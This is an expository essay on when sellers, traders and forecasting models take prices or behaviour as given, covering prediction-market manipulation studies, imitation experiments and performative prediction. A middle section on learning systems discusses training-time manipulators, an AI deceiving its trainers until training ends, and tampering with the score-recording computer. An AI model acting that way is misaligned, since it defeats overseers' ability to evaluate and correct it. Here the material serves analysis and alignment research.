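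If all ten firms bid 20 dollars, the price equals cost and nobody makes a profit. But nine firms can supply only 99 units, so the buyers need at least one unit from the tenth. If the tenth firm bids the cap of 1,000 dollars, it sells only that unit and earns 980 dollars. The other nine still bid 20, but each sells all 11 of its units at 1,000 dollars and earns 10,780 dollars.

Electricity regulators watch for such "pivotal" suppliers because households and businesses hardly change how much power they use from hour to hour when the wholesale price changes. A firm is pivotal if its capacity exceeds the market's spare capacity. In the example, spare capacity is 10 units and each firm can make 11, so every firm is pivotal. If each could make 12, any nine could supply 108 units, which is enough to meet demand, so a firm that bid 1,000 dollars would sell nothing.

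A firm can also become pivotal without growing. If a hundred firms that can make 1.1 units each replace the ten, any 99 of them can supply 108.9 units. No firm is pivotal on an ordinary day, when buyers need 100 units, but every firm is pivotal on a day when they need 109. An observer who had seen only ordinary days could reasonably, but wrongly, conclude that firms with one percent of the market's capacity have to take the price as given.

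Traders can also influence prices through what they know, and their share of trade does not measure this influence. If other people believe that a trader knows something they don't, even a small order from that trader can change what they are willing to pay. *On Price-Taking Behavior in Asymmetric Information Economies* calls this influence "informational size." In its model, a few producers with private information can affect the price through what their behavior reveals. As more copies of the economy are added, each producer's information matters less, and price taking becomes a reasonable description again. The influence of a trader who remains the only source of some information does not shrink in this way.

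### How far one trader moves a prediction market

Researchers can measure a single trader's influence directly in prediction markets. In *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) placed random bets in 817 markets on Manifold, whose users traded in a play currency that they could convert into charitable donations. They bought enough "yes" shares to raise the price by 5 percentage points in one randomly chosen group of markets, bought enough "no" shares to lower it by 5 points in another, and left a third group alone. They selected markets where moving the price this far would cost at most 200 units of the currency, then worth 2 dollars. On average, 27 people had traded in each market.

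The initial gap of 10 points between the "yes" and "no" groups was still 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 points after 30 days and 5.6 points after 60, so other traders had not fully corrected the prices. The gap remained even though automated programs that look for mispriced markets do a large part of the trading on Manifold.

Prices recovered faster in markets with more participants, as the theory would suggest. In the half of the sample with more traders, 33 percent of the gap closed within a week, compared with 17 percent in the other half. In the top quarter, where an average of 56 people had traded, 37 percent closed. The researchers did not assign traders to markets at random, so something else about the busier markets may explain part of the difference.

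Rasooly and Rozzi repeated the experiment in 110 markets that used a currency convertible into dollars, to check whether real money would make traders more vigilant. They moved each price by 4 points, at an average cost of $15.72. The gap between the groups shrank substantially over the next six days but did not disappear. The recovery seemed faster than in the main experiment, though the sample was too small to be sure.

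On Manifold, how far a trade immediately moves the price depends on the reserves of an automated market maker, not on the number of other traders. The market maker is a program that holds "yes" and "no" shares and sells them to anyone at a price that depends on how many of each it holds. In a basic version with 1,000 shares of each kind, the price starts at 50 percent, and pushing it to 55 costs about 105 units of currency. With reserves ten times as large, it would cost ten times as much.

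How long the effect lasts depends on the other traders, who may treat the new price as information. In Rasooly and Rozzi's simulations, 11 traders with fixed and widely differing beliefs undid only about 40 percent of a 5-point push, and traders who adopted the market price as their own belief undid none of it. The experiment fits this explanation. On questions that also appeared on the forecasting site Metaculus, which offered traders an independent estimate, 47 percent of the gap closed in a week, compared with 23 percent on other questions. The difference is suggestive but falls short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

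These results show that small traders can have a lasting effect on a price, which is different from profiting from that effect. A bettor who pushes a price up has to buy at the higher price, so someone who only wants to make money on the bet would bet less if the price effect is large. Influencing the price is valuable to people who care about it for other reasons. Rasooly and Rozzi mention politicians who bet on themselves to look more likely to win.

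*Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, by Bridget Smart and three colleagues, models an election market with 100 well-informed traders and one "whale" who holds a given share of all the money and stubbornly overvalues the contract by 10 percentage points. They ran 100 simulations for each share. The whale needed about 40 percent of the money, about 67 times as much as the average trader, to cause a meaningful error in the price.

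A short calculation in the study explains how the error grows. Each trader's order is proportional to the trader's budget and to the gap between the trader's valuation and the price. Let ρ be the whale's share of the money, W its valuation, V the correct value and m the price. The price settles where purchases and sales balance:

(1 − ρ)(V − m) + ρ(W − m) = 0, or **m − V = ρ(W − V)**

The error in the price is the whale's share of the money multiplied by the error in its valuation. A whale with 40 percent of the money and a valuation 10 points too high shifts the price by 4 points, and one with 10 percent shifts it by 1 point. Influence is again proportional to size, with no threshold at 40 percent. The simulations measured accuracy by squared error, which makes the 4-point shift count sixteen times as much as the 1-point shift, so the effects of smaller whales are hard to distinguish from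 the market's ordinary noise.

By this formula, a trader with a tenth of the money would have to misjudge the contract by 50 points to move the price as far as Rasooly and Rozzi did with 2 dollars. The two markets differ mainly in how strongly the other traders counteract a price change. In the standard version of the simulation, all 100 of them receive fresh information about the election at every step, ignore the price when forming their beliefs, and trade again immediately, so the whale faces a highly elastic residual demand. The experimenters' bets met much less resistance on Manifold, where many markets had few active traders, who may have had little information besides the price.

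The simulated traders can also herd, meaning that they give some weight to the market price in forming their beliefs. With a whale holding 30 percent of the money, weak or moderate herding hardly changes how quickly the price recovers. If the other traders rely on the price completely, it stays wrong for longer and begins to oscillate.

The whale in these simulations is a price taker. The model assumes that every trader, including the whale with its 40 percent of the money, chooses orders as if they could not affect the price. The whale moves the price without trying to, because it has a mistaken belief and a lot of money to trade on it. The simulations therefore measure how much influence a large price taker has, but they don't show what the same trader would do if it took that influence into account.

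## Why agents take prices as given, and what growth changes

A seller may take the price as given for at least four reasons. Its effect on the price may be too small to matter. It may not know it has one. The process that shaped its behavior, such as competition or training, may not reward sellers for using their influence on the price. Or a rule, or the seller's own design, may prevent it from using that influence. All four lead a small seller to behave in nearly the same way, but growth affects them differently.

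### The effect is too small to matter

In the earlier market of a hundred small farms, each farm grows half a unit as a price taker. Suppose one owner, who maximizes profit and knows the demand curve, gradually buys up farms while the others go on growing half a unit each. With one farm, the owner grows 0.495 units. Output per farm falls to 0.458 with ten farms, 0.375 with fifty, and 0.333 with all hundred, which is the monopolist's output spread over a hundred farms. The owner's goal and decision rule stay the same throughout, and output per farm falls only because a higher price benefits more of the owner's output.

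The change can also come suddenly. Suppose it takes a dollar's worth of effort to work out how the farm's output affects the price, and the gain from knowing this reaches a dollar only when the farm supplies about a tenth of the market. An owner who weighs the effort against the gain will behave exactly like a price taker up to that point and then cut output by 8 percent. Nobody could predict the cut from records of the years when the owner had two or five percent of the market.

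One might object that this owner was never a partial agent. On this view, the small farmer is a full agent who correctly believes that the farm's output does not affect the price. In the general formula, dy/dx is zero, so a partial agent would have nothing to drop.

The objection is right about this kind of price taker, exactly so in Aumann's market with a continuum of traders and very nearly so for a farm with one percent of an ordinary market. The owner was always willing to use any influence worth using, so there was no partial agency for growth to end. How such sellers behave before and after they grow is therefore not evidence about whether partial agency can last.

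Demski had similar doubts about the term, and at the end of *Partial Agency* he calls the concept "probably confused". He gives two examples. Declining to tamper with its own reward signal doesn't make an agent partial, presumably because tampering would not bring about what it wants. An agent that cares only about the present may just have an unusual preference about time. For the word to mean something, a partial agent must leave unused some influence that would get it more of what it wants. A large seller can leave its influence on prices unused because of ignorance, selection or a rule.

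### The seller does not know about the effect

Suppose the sole seller in the earlier example believes that the price varies around some average regardless of its own output, and estimates that average from past prices. It will settle at the price taker's output of 50 units, where the price is the 50 dollars it predicted. It gives up 417 dollars of profit every day, but its forecasts are perfect and nothing in its records would correct the mistake.

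The economist Alan Kirman began studying mistakes of this kind in the 1970s. He considered two firms with similar products, where each firm's sales depend on both prices but each firm thinks they depend only on its own. Unlike the sole seller, these firms account for the effect of their own price. Their mistake is to ignore the effect of their rival's price, and it can survive in the same way.

Suppose each firm's sales are 100 − 2p + r, where p is its own price and r its rival's, and production costs nothing. Two firms that knew this and took each other's price as given would each charge 33.33 dollars. Now suppose both charge 40 dollars and sell 60 units each. If each believes its sales are 120 − 1.5p, it expects to sell those 60 units and thinks 40 dollars is the most profitable price. Both could also stay at 25 dollars, selling 75 units each, if they believed their sales were 150 − 3p.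 Kirman concluded that misinformed firms can have self-fulfilling expectations, so that the outcome depends on what they believe.

Anufriev, Kopanyi and Tuinstra compare two ways such firms might learn. Firms that fit a straight line to their own past prices and sales end up in one of these self-sustaining situations. Firms that use gradient learning instead adjust the price in whatever direction raises profit. If firms can switch between the two methods, gradient learning can become unstable. Profits then fall, and firms go back to fitting lines. This cycle may repeat indefinitely.

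More records may not help a seller discover its own effect on the price. Suppose demand varies from day to day, and the sole seller adjusts its output to the price. When demand is P = 100 − Q, it sells 50 units at 50 dollars, and when demand is P = 120 − Q, it sells 60 units at 60 dollars. High output goes with high prices in its records, so a seller who searched them for its own effect would conclude that producing more raises the price.

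The seller would learn how its output affects the price if it changed its output for reasons unrelated to demand. If it alternates between 45 and 55 units, the price will average 55 dollars on the 45-unit days and 45 dollars on the 55-unit days. The experiment costs about 37 dollars a day in lost profit and reveals an effect worth 417 dollars a day. A seller who tracks only the average price is estimating one parameter. According to *Learning Underspecified Models* (2022), a monopolist needs to estimate at least two for its method to work for a wide range of demand curves. Two are enough, and they can be the slope and intercept of a straight line fitted to prices and quantities, even if the true demand curve is not straight.

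A firm's effect on the price becomes much easier to detect as the firm grows. Suppose random events move the price by about 5 dollars in either direction each day. If the sole seller spends ten days at each output, it will estimate the 10-dollar difference with a typical error of about 2 dollars. A firm with one percent of the market that also varies its output by ten percent changes the price by only 10 cents, and would need about 100,000 days at each output to estimate that change with the same percentage error. A small firm may therefore never detect its effect on the price, however careful it is, even though a large firm can do so within weeks.

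A seller can also exploit its effect on the price without estimating a demand curve. It could keep changing its output in the same direction as long as its profit rises, and reverse direction when its profit falls. Starting from 50 units, the sole seller would raise its profit with each small cut until its output was near the monopolist's 33.3 units.

This requires the seller to vary its output, because it only observes the profit from the quantity it chose. Demski's later post *The Credit Assignment Problem* draws a related contrast. A forecaster who gave rain a 30 percent chance learns whether it rained, and therefore which way the forecast should have moved. An agent that acts learns how well its action worked, but not how well another would have. Demski tentatively concludes that an agent must learn to predict the value of actions before it can learn to act. If so, how an agent handles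 its effect on prices depends heavily on what its predictive part leaves out.

### Competition that rewards beating a rival

Sellers can also end up producing as price takers do even when they know that they affect the price and could find out by how much. In *The Evolution of Walrasian Behavior*, Vega-Redondo (1997) showed that this happens when firms with the same costs copy the output of whichever firm earned the most and occasionally try a different quantity. In the long run, they almost always produce the price-taking, or Walrasian, quantity. The result holds for any fixed number of firms from two up.

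Consider two firms that each have costs of q² and face the demand P = 100 − Q.

| First firm's output | Second firm's output | Price | First firm's profit | Second firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 60 | 800 | 800 |
| 25 | 20 | 55 | 750 | 700 |
| 25 | 25 | 50 | 625 | 625 |
| 30 | 25 | 45 | 450 | 500 |

At 20 units each, the firms are in a Cournot equilibrium, so neither can gain by changing its output alone. If the first firm raises its output to 25 units, its profit falls from 800 dollars to 750. But its rival's profit falls to 700, so the rival copies the first firm, which now earns more. Both then earn only 625 dollars. If the first firm then tries 30 units, it earns less than its rival and goes back to 25.

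With these costs, the difference between the two firms' profits works out as

(q₁ − q₂)·(P − q₁ − q₂)

The larger firm therefore earns more whenever the price exceeds q₁ + q₂, the average of the two firms' marginal costs. Since P is 100 − q₁ − q₂, the larger firm earns more when total output is below 50, and the smaller firm earns more when it is above 50. Copying the higher earner therefore moves total output toward 50 from either side. When each firm produces 25 units, marginal cost equals the price of 50 dollars.

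As in the Naiver's Paradox, the price effect drops out when we compare the two firms' profits, because both sell at the same price. A firm that cuts its output from 25 units to 20 raises its profit by 75 dollars, but its rival gains 125 because it sells more units at the new price.

Size does not weaken this mechanism, since each firm here has half the market. The outcome depends on which firms compare themselves with each other. Suppose two towns have two firms each, and each firm produces 20 units in one town and 25 in the other. A firm that copied the highest earner across both towns would produce 20 units, because firms producing 20 earn 800 dollars each and firms producing 25 earn 625. If one owner buys both firms in the higher-output town, there is no local rival left to imitate, and an owner who maximizes profit will produce 33.3 units in total instead of 50.

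*Submodularity and the Evolution of Walrasian Behavior* (Schipper, 2004) extended the result to a wider class of situations, including the use of shared resources. In a shared fishery, for example, the boat that catches the most may earn the most even as the stock declines, so other boats copy it.

The result is also fragile in theory. *Imitation and the evolution of Walrasian behavior* (Apesteguia, Huck and colleagues, 2010) proved that it fails if costs differ even slightly between firms. An example suggests why. Suppose the first firm can produce each unit for ten cents less than the second, both make 25 units, and the first tries 24. It earns 650.40 dollars and its rival 650, so the rival copies it and cuts output too. With equal costs, the first firm would have earned 648 and its rival would not have copied it. A firm with a permanent cost advantage can thus lead the others to raise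 or lower output, and every common level of output will occur some of the time. When Apesteguia and colleagues tested this with people, however, the price-taking outcome still predicted the results well.

### Copying in laboratory markets

Huck, Normann and Oechssler (1997), in *Learning in Cournot Oligopoly*, put 120 students into markets of four firms for 40 rounds. Demand was P = 100 − Q and each unit cost 1 to make. In each round after the first, a student had a two-thirds chance of being allowed to change output. Each student's pay depended on their own profits, so nobody earned anything for beating a rival.

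In this market, total output would be 49.5 units if firms maximized their joint profit, 79.2 in a Cournot equilibrium, and 99 if firms were price takers. The students' output over the last 20 rounds depended on what they could see.

| What the students knew | Average total output |
|---|---|
| Demand and costs, and the others' combined output | 82.6 |
| Demand and costs, and each rival's output and profit | 91.6 |
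| Only their own profit | 93.6 |
| A rough description of the market, and each rival's output and profit | 96.4 |
| Nothing about the market, but each rival's output and profit | 138.9 |

Among students who knew demand and costs, those who could also see their rivals' individual profits produced 9 units more. The groups differed in no other way, so this is good evidence that the temptation to copy a successful rival makes markets more competitive. Students who had a rough description of the market and could see their rivals came closest on average to the price-taking output, excluding one of six groups, in which a student chose 99 or 100 units in nearly every late round. Students who could see their rivals but knew nothing about the market lost money in almost every round, and Huck and colleagues suspected that some had not understood the situation.

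High output alone does not show that people are copying. Students who saw only their own profit had nobody to copy, yet they still produced 93.6 units. Even when students had all the information, copying the highest earner helped explain the decisions of only 6 of the 24. Two thirds moved at least part of the way toward their own most profitable response.

Forty rounds may also have been too few. In *From Imitation to Collusion* (2012), Friedman, Huck and colleagues ran a similar experiment for 1,200 rounds of four seconds each, with 72 participants in markets of two or three firms. They told participants nothing about demand but showed them everyone's output and profit after each round. In the two-firm markets, each firm would produce 6 units if both were price takers, 3 in a Cournot equilibrium, and 0.1, the smallest amount allowed, if they maximized joint profit.

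For the first 50 rounds, the results resembled those of earlier experiments, with a median output of 4.54 units. Output then fell below the Cournot level, to a median of 0.28 units over the last 400 rounds, and the median price rose from about 14 to 107. With three firms, median output fell more slowly, from 3.46 units to 2.08, but still ended below the Cournot level of 2.67.

The participants had stopped copying the highest earner and increasingly matched their rivals' average output. To some extent, they also kept changing their output in whichever direction had last raised their profit. When two firms cut output together, both earn more and both keep cutting. If one expands, the other soon matches it, so the gain does not last. Because of this matching, participants moved the price together, which made it worthwhile for them to use their influence on it.

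Price taking disappeared in this experiment once participants changed how they responded to success, even though no firm grew and the firms' share of the market, the demand curve and the information they received stayed the same. Imitation can keep large sellers from exploiting their influence over the price, but only while they continue to imitate.

### Free riders in a learning system

Demski's explanation of why training often produces partial agents works in much the same way as Vega-Redondo's. Suppose that a neural network could give a slightly worse answer to one question and thereby change the data so that the next question is easy. Training will penalize the parts of the network responsible for the worse answer. On the next question, it will strengthen every part that answers correctly, including parts that did nothing to make the question easy, which Demski calls parasites in *Partial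 Agency*.

A forecasting program that weighs two hypotheses illustrates this. After each question, it multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability that hypothesis gave to the correct answer. The first hypothesis, the manipulator, distorts every other answer to make the next question easier. Each distortion reduces its weight by 10 percent relative to the second hypothesis, the free rider, which answers honestly and does just as well on the easy questions. If the manipulator starts with 90 percent of the weight and the free rider with 10 percent, they will be level after about 21 distorted answers. By then the manipulator may no longer have enough weight to change the program's answers, in which case the questions stop being easy. The program would have been more accurate overall if the manipulator had kept control of its answers, just as the two firms would have earned more by staying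 at 20 units.

The argument depends on free riders. Demski notes that the manipulation could survive if the same parts of the network both cause the easy question and exploit it. This might happen if training produced what alignment researchers call an inner optimizer, a coherent process inside the network that pursues a goal of its own. Other parts might be unable to exploit its strategy because they don't model it. The market equivalent would be a merger that leaves no rival to benefit from a higher price. Reinforcement learning is also designed to credit actions for rewards that may come much later, so it can favor strategies that question-by-question training would not.

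Free riders can also destroy cooperation that designers want. *The Credit Assignment Problem* describes systems that the computer scientist John Holland began developing in the 1970s, in which small programs paid one another for useful services. Some programs grew rich by activating others that did the real work. One group of researchers responded by selecting whole sets of programs according to their combined performance. This makes it harder for a program to profit at the expense of the others in its set. But it would also reward a set that manipulated its own future data, for the same reason that comparing firms between towns rewards restraint.

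In the discussion of *Partial Agency*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah proposed a different explanation. Shah imagined a learning process outside the universe that runs all of history, scores the result, adjusts the agent and starts again. Such a process would produce a full agent. Real learning processes have to work with fragments of history, and usually treat each fragment as an independent sample. They ignore how one fragment influences the next, so the agents they produce do not learn to use that influence.

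Demski at first leaned toward agreeing but came to think that independence was irrelevant. His counterexample was Solomonoff induction, an idealized prediction method that considers every computable hypothesis and does not assume that observations are independent. It still scores each hypothesis only on its predictions, regardless of how much weight the hypothesis had when it changed the data, so a free rider can overtake a manipulator there too. Shah replied that independence was meant only as an especially clear example.

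They disagreed more about capable systems. Shah doubted that designers could rely on particular kinds of partial agency, because a system able to reason could work out what its training had omitted. If it were really trying to maximize some simple function of the world's history, it should then start using every channel. Shah also thought that the kinds of partial agency designers could encourage would handicap powerful systems too much. Demski answered that he claimed only that training can encourage partial agency if "the rules of the game remain intact", and that a very intelligent organism might change the rules.

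Hubinger raised two further difficulties. A full agent can look shortsighted during training, either because it discounts the future or because it is deceiving its trainers. Full agents may also be simpler than partial ones, so a learning process that favors simple solutions would tend to find them. Demski suggested in reply to the second point that what a process finds early can differ from what it favors in the limit. Simple manipulators may appear, but if manipulation carries a cost, they will eventually lose. Demski accepted Hubinger's other points.

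The possibility of deception weakens the free-rider argument more than simplicity does. Free riders outgrow a manipulator because manipulation slows its growth but not theirs. An agent that waits until after training to manipulate anything avoids this slowdown, so free riders don't outgrow it. It is like a firm that matches its rival's 25 units for years, buys the rival, and then cuts total output by a third.

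Wei Dai, another participant in the discussion, pointed out that a capable system might improve its score on the current question by tampering with the computer that records the score. Demski agreed that this was possible. Training one question at a time removes the reward for influencing future questions, but it does not by itself stop a system from altering what its answers are compared with instead of improving them.

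### A rule or a built-in restriction

A seller may also know exactly what it could gain by withholding output but refrain because a law, a contract or its owner forbids it. A programmer can build a similar restriction into software, for example by leaving the price effect out of the quantity that a pricing program maximizes. In either case the restriction can stay the same as the seller grows, but obeying it costs more. In the farm example, it costs one farm an eighth of a cent and the owner of all hundred 417 dollars. Whether the seller keeps obeying the rule as that cost rises depends on how the rule is enforced.

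Demski is skeptical of building in such restrictions by balancing a full agent's incentives so that it is indifferent to a channel. If a training process neither rewards nor punishes the use of a channel, agents that use it for some other reason can still appear, and nothing removes them. In his free-rider argument, by contrast, manipulators are at a disadvantage.

### Telling the causes apart

Small sellers behave alike whatever their reasons for taking prices as given, so a test to distinguish those reasons has to change something about the seller. Suppose a tester makes three changes to a price-taking seller, keeping the earlier ones in place. The tester first gives the seller a large share of the market, then tells it how its output affects the price, and finally trains it on its own profit instead of its rank among rivals.

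| Why the seller takes the price as given | Large market share | Demand curve revealed | Trained on its own profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its effect was too small | Cuts output | Output stays low | Output stays low |
| It didn't know about the effect | No change at first | Cuts output | Output stays low |
| Selection favored beating rivals | No change | Little change | Cuts output over time |
| A rule forbids using the effect | No change | No change | No change while the rule holds |

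The table assumes that the seller whose effect was too small already knows the demand curve, and that behavior has a single cause, though it often has several. In the markets that Huck and colleagues studied, students who could see their rivals' individual results produced about 5 fewer units in total when they also had full information about demand and costs, which suggests that ignorance explained part of their high output. Hiding these results reduced total output by another 9 units, to slightly above the Cournot level.

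A tester can check for ignorance without making the seller larger by asking it to predict the price at several levels of its own output. A seller that predicts correctly but still ignores its effect on the price must have another reason for doing so. Friedman and colleagues ran a similar test after their experiment, paying participants for correct answers about which changes in output would raise their profit. Most knew that a firm could gain by expanding when everyone was restricting output, but very few knew that a firm in the Cournot equilibrium does best to keep its output unchanged. Yet these participants had kept prices far above cost for hundreds of rounds, so a seller that fails such a quiz may still have learned to exploit its effect on the price.

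A test can also be too short. Someone who watched Friedman and colleagues' two-firm markets for only 50 rounds would have seen nearly competitive behavior and had no reason to expect the prices that followed. A rule is the hardest cause to confirm, because a seller that obeys it and a seller that is waiting for a better opportunity give the same results in every column. To tell them apart, the tester would have to offer a large gain from breaking the rule in a situation the seller cannot tell from a real one, or examine how the seller makes its decisions.

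## Prediction systems that take people's behaviour as given

A company that makes forecasts about people can be in much the same position as a seller. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) describes a bank whose scoring model rates an applicant as likely to default. The bank therefore charges a higher interest rate, and the higher payments make default more likely, so the forecast helps to make itself true. A forecast can also make itself false. If a hospital's model flags a patient as likely to return soon after discharge, staff may arrange extra care that keeps the patient at home.

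Researchers call it performative prediction when using a model changes the data that will later determine how accurate it was. A bank can take borrowers' behaviour as given, as a price taker does with the price, and fit its model to that behaviour. Or it can choose a model partly for how the model will change that behaviour.

### Stable and optimal models

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner trace the problem to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that economic forecasting was impossible because an authoritative forecast would change the events it described. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a published forecast can still come true. Suppose voters react to a forecast of a candidate's vote share, so that a forecast of 0 percent leads to a result above 0 and a forecast of 100 percent leads to a result below 100. Suppose also that the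 result never jumps as the forecast changes. Then some forecast between 0 and 100 percent must equal the result it produces.

Juan Perdomo and three colleagues brought the idea into machine learning in 2020. Let θ stand for a model's settings, D(θ) for the data people produce once the model is in use, and ℓ(θ; z) for the loss, or penalty for error, on one data point z. The model's performative risk is its average loss on the data it brings about:

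**PR(θ) = E[ℓ(θ; z)], with z drawn from D(θ)**

A model's settings affect its performative risk in two ways, through the model's answers and through the data it produces. A model is stable if no other model would do better on the data that this one produces. It is optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk, which is measured for each model on the data that model would itself produce.

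*Strategically Deceptive Model Deployment in Performative Prediction* (Sanguino Bautiste, Kehrenberg and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a bank that lends to a stronger and a weaker group of applicants. The bank forecasts that a share ½ + θ of the stronger group and ½ − θ of the weaker group will repay. The true shares are ½ + μ + εθ and ½ − μ − εθ, where μ is each group's distance from ½ without the forecast's influence and ε is the strength of that influence. Under squared error, the stable model has θ = μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal one has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε). If μ and ε are both 0.2, θ is 0.25 in the stable model and about 0.33 in the optimal one.

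| | Stable model | Optimal model |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast repayment, stronger group | 75% | 83.3% |
| Actual repayment, stronger group | 75% | 76.7% |
| Forecast repayment, weaker group | 25% | 16.7% |
| Actual repayment, weaker group | 25% | 23.3% |
| Average squared error | 0.1875 | 0.1833 |

The stable model's forecasts are exactly right. The optimal model exaggerates the difference between the groups but has lower error, because the exaggeration widens the actual difference between them and makes each borrower's outcome less uncertain. Under the optimal model, some weaker applicants default who would have repaid under the stable one.

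A bank that only refits its model to recent data will end up at the stable model. If it starts by forecasting a 50 percent repayment rate for everyone, 70 percent of the stronger group repay, so it raises that group's forecast to 70 percent. Then 74 percent repay, then 74.8 percent, and the forecast and the repayment rate both settle at 75 percent. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges as long as the data respond weakly enough to the model, relative to how sharply the loss rises when the model's settings are wrong. Without such conditions, retraining may never settle, like the seller who alternated between 40 and 60 units.

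Once the bank reaches the stable model, nothing in its data gives it a reason to try a different one. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare this to an echo chamber. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) points out that some problems have more than one stable model. Which one a company reaches may therefore depend on the model it started with.

### Learning and steering

Hardt and colleagues use "learning" for fitting a model to existing data and "steering" for choosing a model because of how it changes the data. In the comparison with markets, the stable model corresponds to the competitive equilibrium and the optimal model to the monopolist's choice.

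Suppose one company's app forecasts how many minutes a commute will take. The true average is 10 minutes whatever the app shows. If the app shows 10, travel times have a variance of 9, so they typically differ from the average by 3 minutes. If it shows a longer time, fewer drivers speed or gamble on shortcuts, and travel times vary less. For a forecast m between 10 and 14, the variance is 9 − 2(m − 10).

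The expected squared error of a forecast is this variance plus the square of the forecast's distance from the true average:

9 − 2(m − 10) + (m − 10)²

A forecast of 10 minutes has an error of 9. The best forecast is 11. It is wrong by a minute on average, which adds 1 to the error, but it reduces the variance to 7, for a total of 8. In terms of learning alone, 11 is worse than 10, because its error would be 10 on the travel times that drivers produce when the app shows 10. Steering then reduces the error by 2, to 8.

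A company that only fits its forecast to past travel times will keep publishing 10, like the seller who tracked only the average price. It could find out that 11 does better by running an experiment, as many online companies routinely do when they show different versions of a page to different users. If the company shows 10 to half its users and 11 to the other half, and keeps whichever forecast has the smaller error, it will switch to 11. This will happen even if nobody at the company intends to influence drivers or knows that the forecast does.

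### How much steering can gain

Hardt and colleagues measure the scope for steering by performative power, which is how far a firm can change people's behavior, on average, by changing its algorithm. The definition requires a choice of population, of the actions f open to the firm, and of a way to measure the distance between two kinds of behavior. Write z(u) for what person u does now and z_f(u) for what the same person would do if the firm took action f. Performative power is

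**P = max over f of the average over all u of E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]**

Strictly, performative power is the least upper bound, in case no single action reaches the maximum. In the commuting example, suppose half the drivers take 7 minutes and the other half take 13. A forecast of 11 moves each driver's time about 0.35 minutes closer to 10. If the company can choose any forecast from 10 to 11, its performative power is therefore about 0.35 minutes.

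An investigator can estimate performative power without deciding which firms belong to the same market. Hardt and colleagues argue that older measures of market power work badly for online platforms. The Lerner index requires a competitive benchmark, and nobody knows what the benchmark would be for a free video site. Market share is unreliable when opening an account is free and many account holders are inactive. If a regulator overlooked one of the firm's competitors, measured performative power would still reflect that competitor, because people who can use an alternative respond less to the firm's actions.

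Their first theorem, Proposition 1, limits what a firm can gain by steering. Let L be the loss's sensitivity to the data, meaning the fastest rate at which the loss can change as a data point moves. If θ_SL is the model fitted to past data and θ_PO is the optimal model, then

**PR(θ_SL) ≤ PR(θ_PO) + 4·L·P**

The proof compares the data under the old model, which produced the training data, with the data under the fitted model and the optimal model. No action can move the average person further than P from their present behavior, so the data under any two models differ by at most 2P, which changes a model's average loss by at most 2LP. The fitted model's risk is therefore at most 2LP above its loss on the old data. That loss is no higher than the optimal model's loss on the old data, which is at most 2LP above the optimal model's risk. The fitted model's risk therefore exceeds the optimal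 model's by at most 4LP.

If P is zero, a firm can do no better than learn from its data. If P is small, steering can help only slightly. If the loss also curves upward at a rate of at least γ around its minimum, the settings of the two models differ by at most √(8LP/γ).

### Many forecasters

Now suppose ten companies offer commuting forecasts. Each driver follows one app, chosen at random, and each company measures its error over all drivers. One company's forecast then counts for only a tenth of the variance. If the others publish 10, its best choice is 10.1, which adds 0.01 to its error through lower accuracy but takes 0.02 off the variance, so its total error falls by 0.01. The error of each of the other nine falls by 0.02 without any change to its forecast.

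The best shift is the same whatever the others do, so in equilibrium every company makes it.

| Number of companies | Each one's forecast | Gain from shifting alone | Squared error when all shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 1 | 8 |
| 2 | 10.5 | 0.25 | 8.25 |
| 10 | 10.1 | 0.01 | 8.81 |
| 100 | 10.01 | 0.0001 | 8.98 |

The gain shrinks with the square of the company's size, as it did for sellers.

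In an equilibrium like this one, where each firm accounts for its own influence and takes the others' models as given, a firm's loss exceeds the lowest loss possible on the existing data by at most L times that firm's performative power (Hardt and colleagues, Proposition 2). With ten companies, the variance in equilibrium is 8.8 and each company's error is 8.81, so each does only 0.01 worse than the best forecast for the existing data.

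Corollary 3 covers the case where the number of firms goes to infinity. If C firms have the same loss and people choose among them at random, each firm has at most 1/C of a monopolist's performative power. As C grows, the equilibrium approaches a stable point of the monopolist's problem, which in this case is a forecast of 10.

That result depends on the companies acting separately. Ten companies that agreed to publish 11 would each have an error of 8, as a monopolist would. They would need a way to enforce the agreement, because a company that secretly went back to 10.1 would cut its error to 7.19. Hardt and colleagues mention common ownership, where the same large investors hold shares in all the competitors, as one route to collusion. Ten copies of the same program might also change their predictions together.

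Competition between just two firms can remove performative power. Hardt and colleagues model two firms that each set a threshold for accepting people. Everyone can switch freely to the firm with the lower threshold, and neither firm will accept a loss. They prove that neither firm has any performative power in equilibrium, much as two firms that undercut each other's prices end up with no markup.

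### Where the bound gives little protection

The bound in Proposition 1 can be far above the actual gain. In the commuting example, L is 8, because the squared error changes fastest when the app shows 11 minutes and a driver takes 7. The bound for a sole company is 4 × 8 × 0.35, or about 11, although its error is only 9 to begin with and steering reduces it by 1. With ten companies, the bound falls to a tenth of its previous value, about 1.1, while the actual gain falls to a hundredth of its previous value. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner acknowledge that the bound is not necessarily tight. Low performative power therefore limits how much a company can gain from steering, but high power doesn't establish that it gains anything.

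The assumption that each company measures its error over all drivers matters more. A company would more naturally measure it over its own users. A company with a tenth, or even a thousandth, of the drivers then influences everyone who counts toward its error, so it publishes 11 and reduces its error from 9 to 8, as a monopolist would. Proposition 1 still holds, but P has to be calculated over the same people as the error, and for them it is 0.35 minutes however few they are. Dividing a market among many companies removes the incentive to steer only if each company's success depends on people it cannot influence, or if users notice and leave.

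Performative power also describes a firm at one moment, given the actions available to it then. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give the example of a traffic service used by millions, whose influence on the roads would shrink if a competitor took some of its users. A firm's power can also grow without any change to its software. If nine of the ten commuting companies closed, the last would have ten times its former power over drivers as a whole. A company that only retrains on past data would still publish a forecast of 10 minutes, while one that experiments would move from 10.1 to 11, so the difference between their forecasts would grow from six seconds to a minute.

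A firm can gain performative power from new abilities as well as from growth. In the threshold model, Hardt and colleagues show that a firm has the most performative power when it can tailor its decisions to each individual, because a single rule for everyone pushes some people less than an individual rule could.

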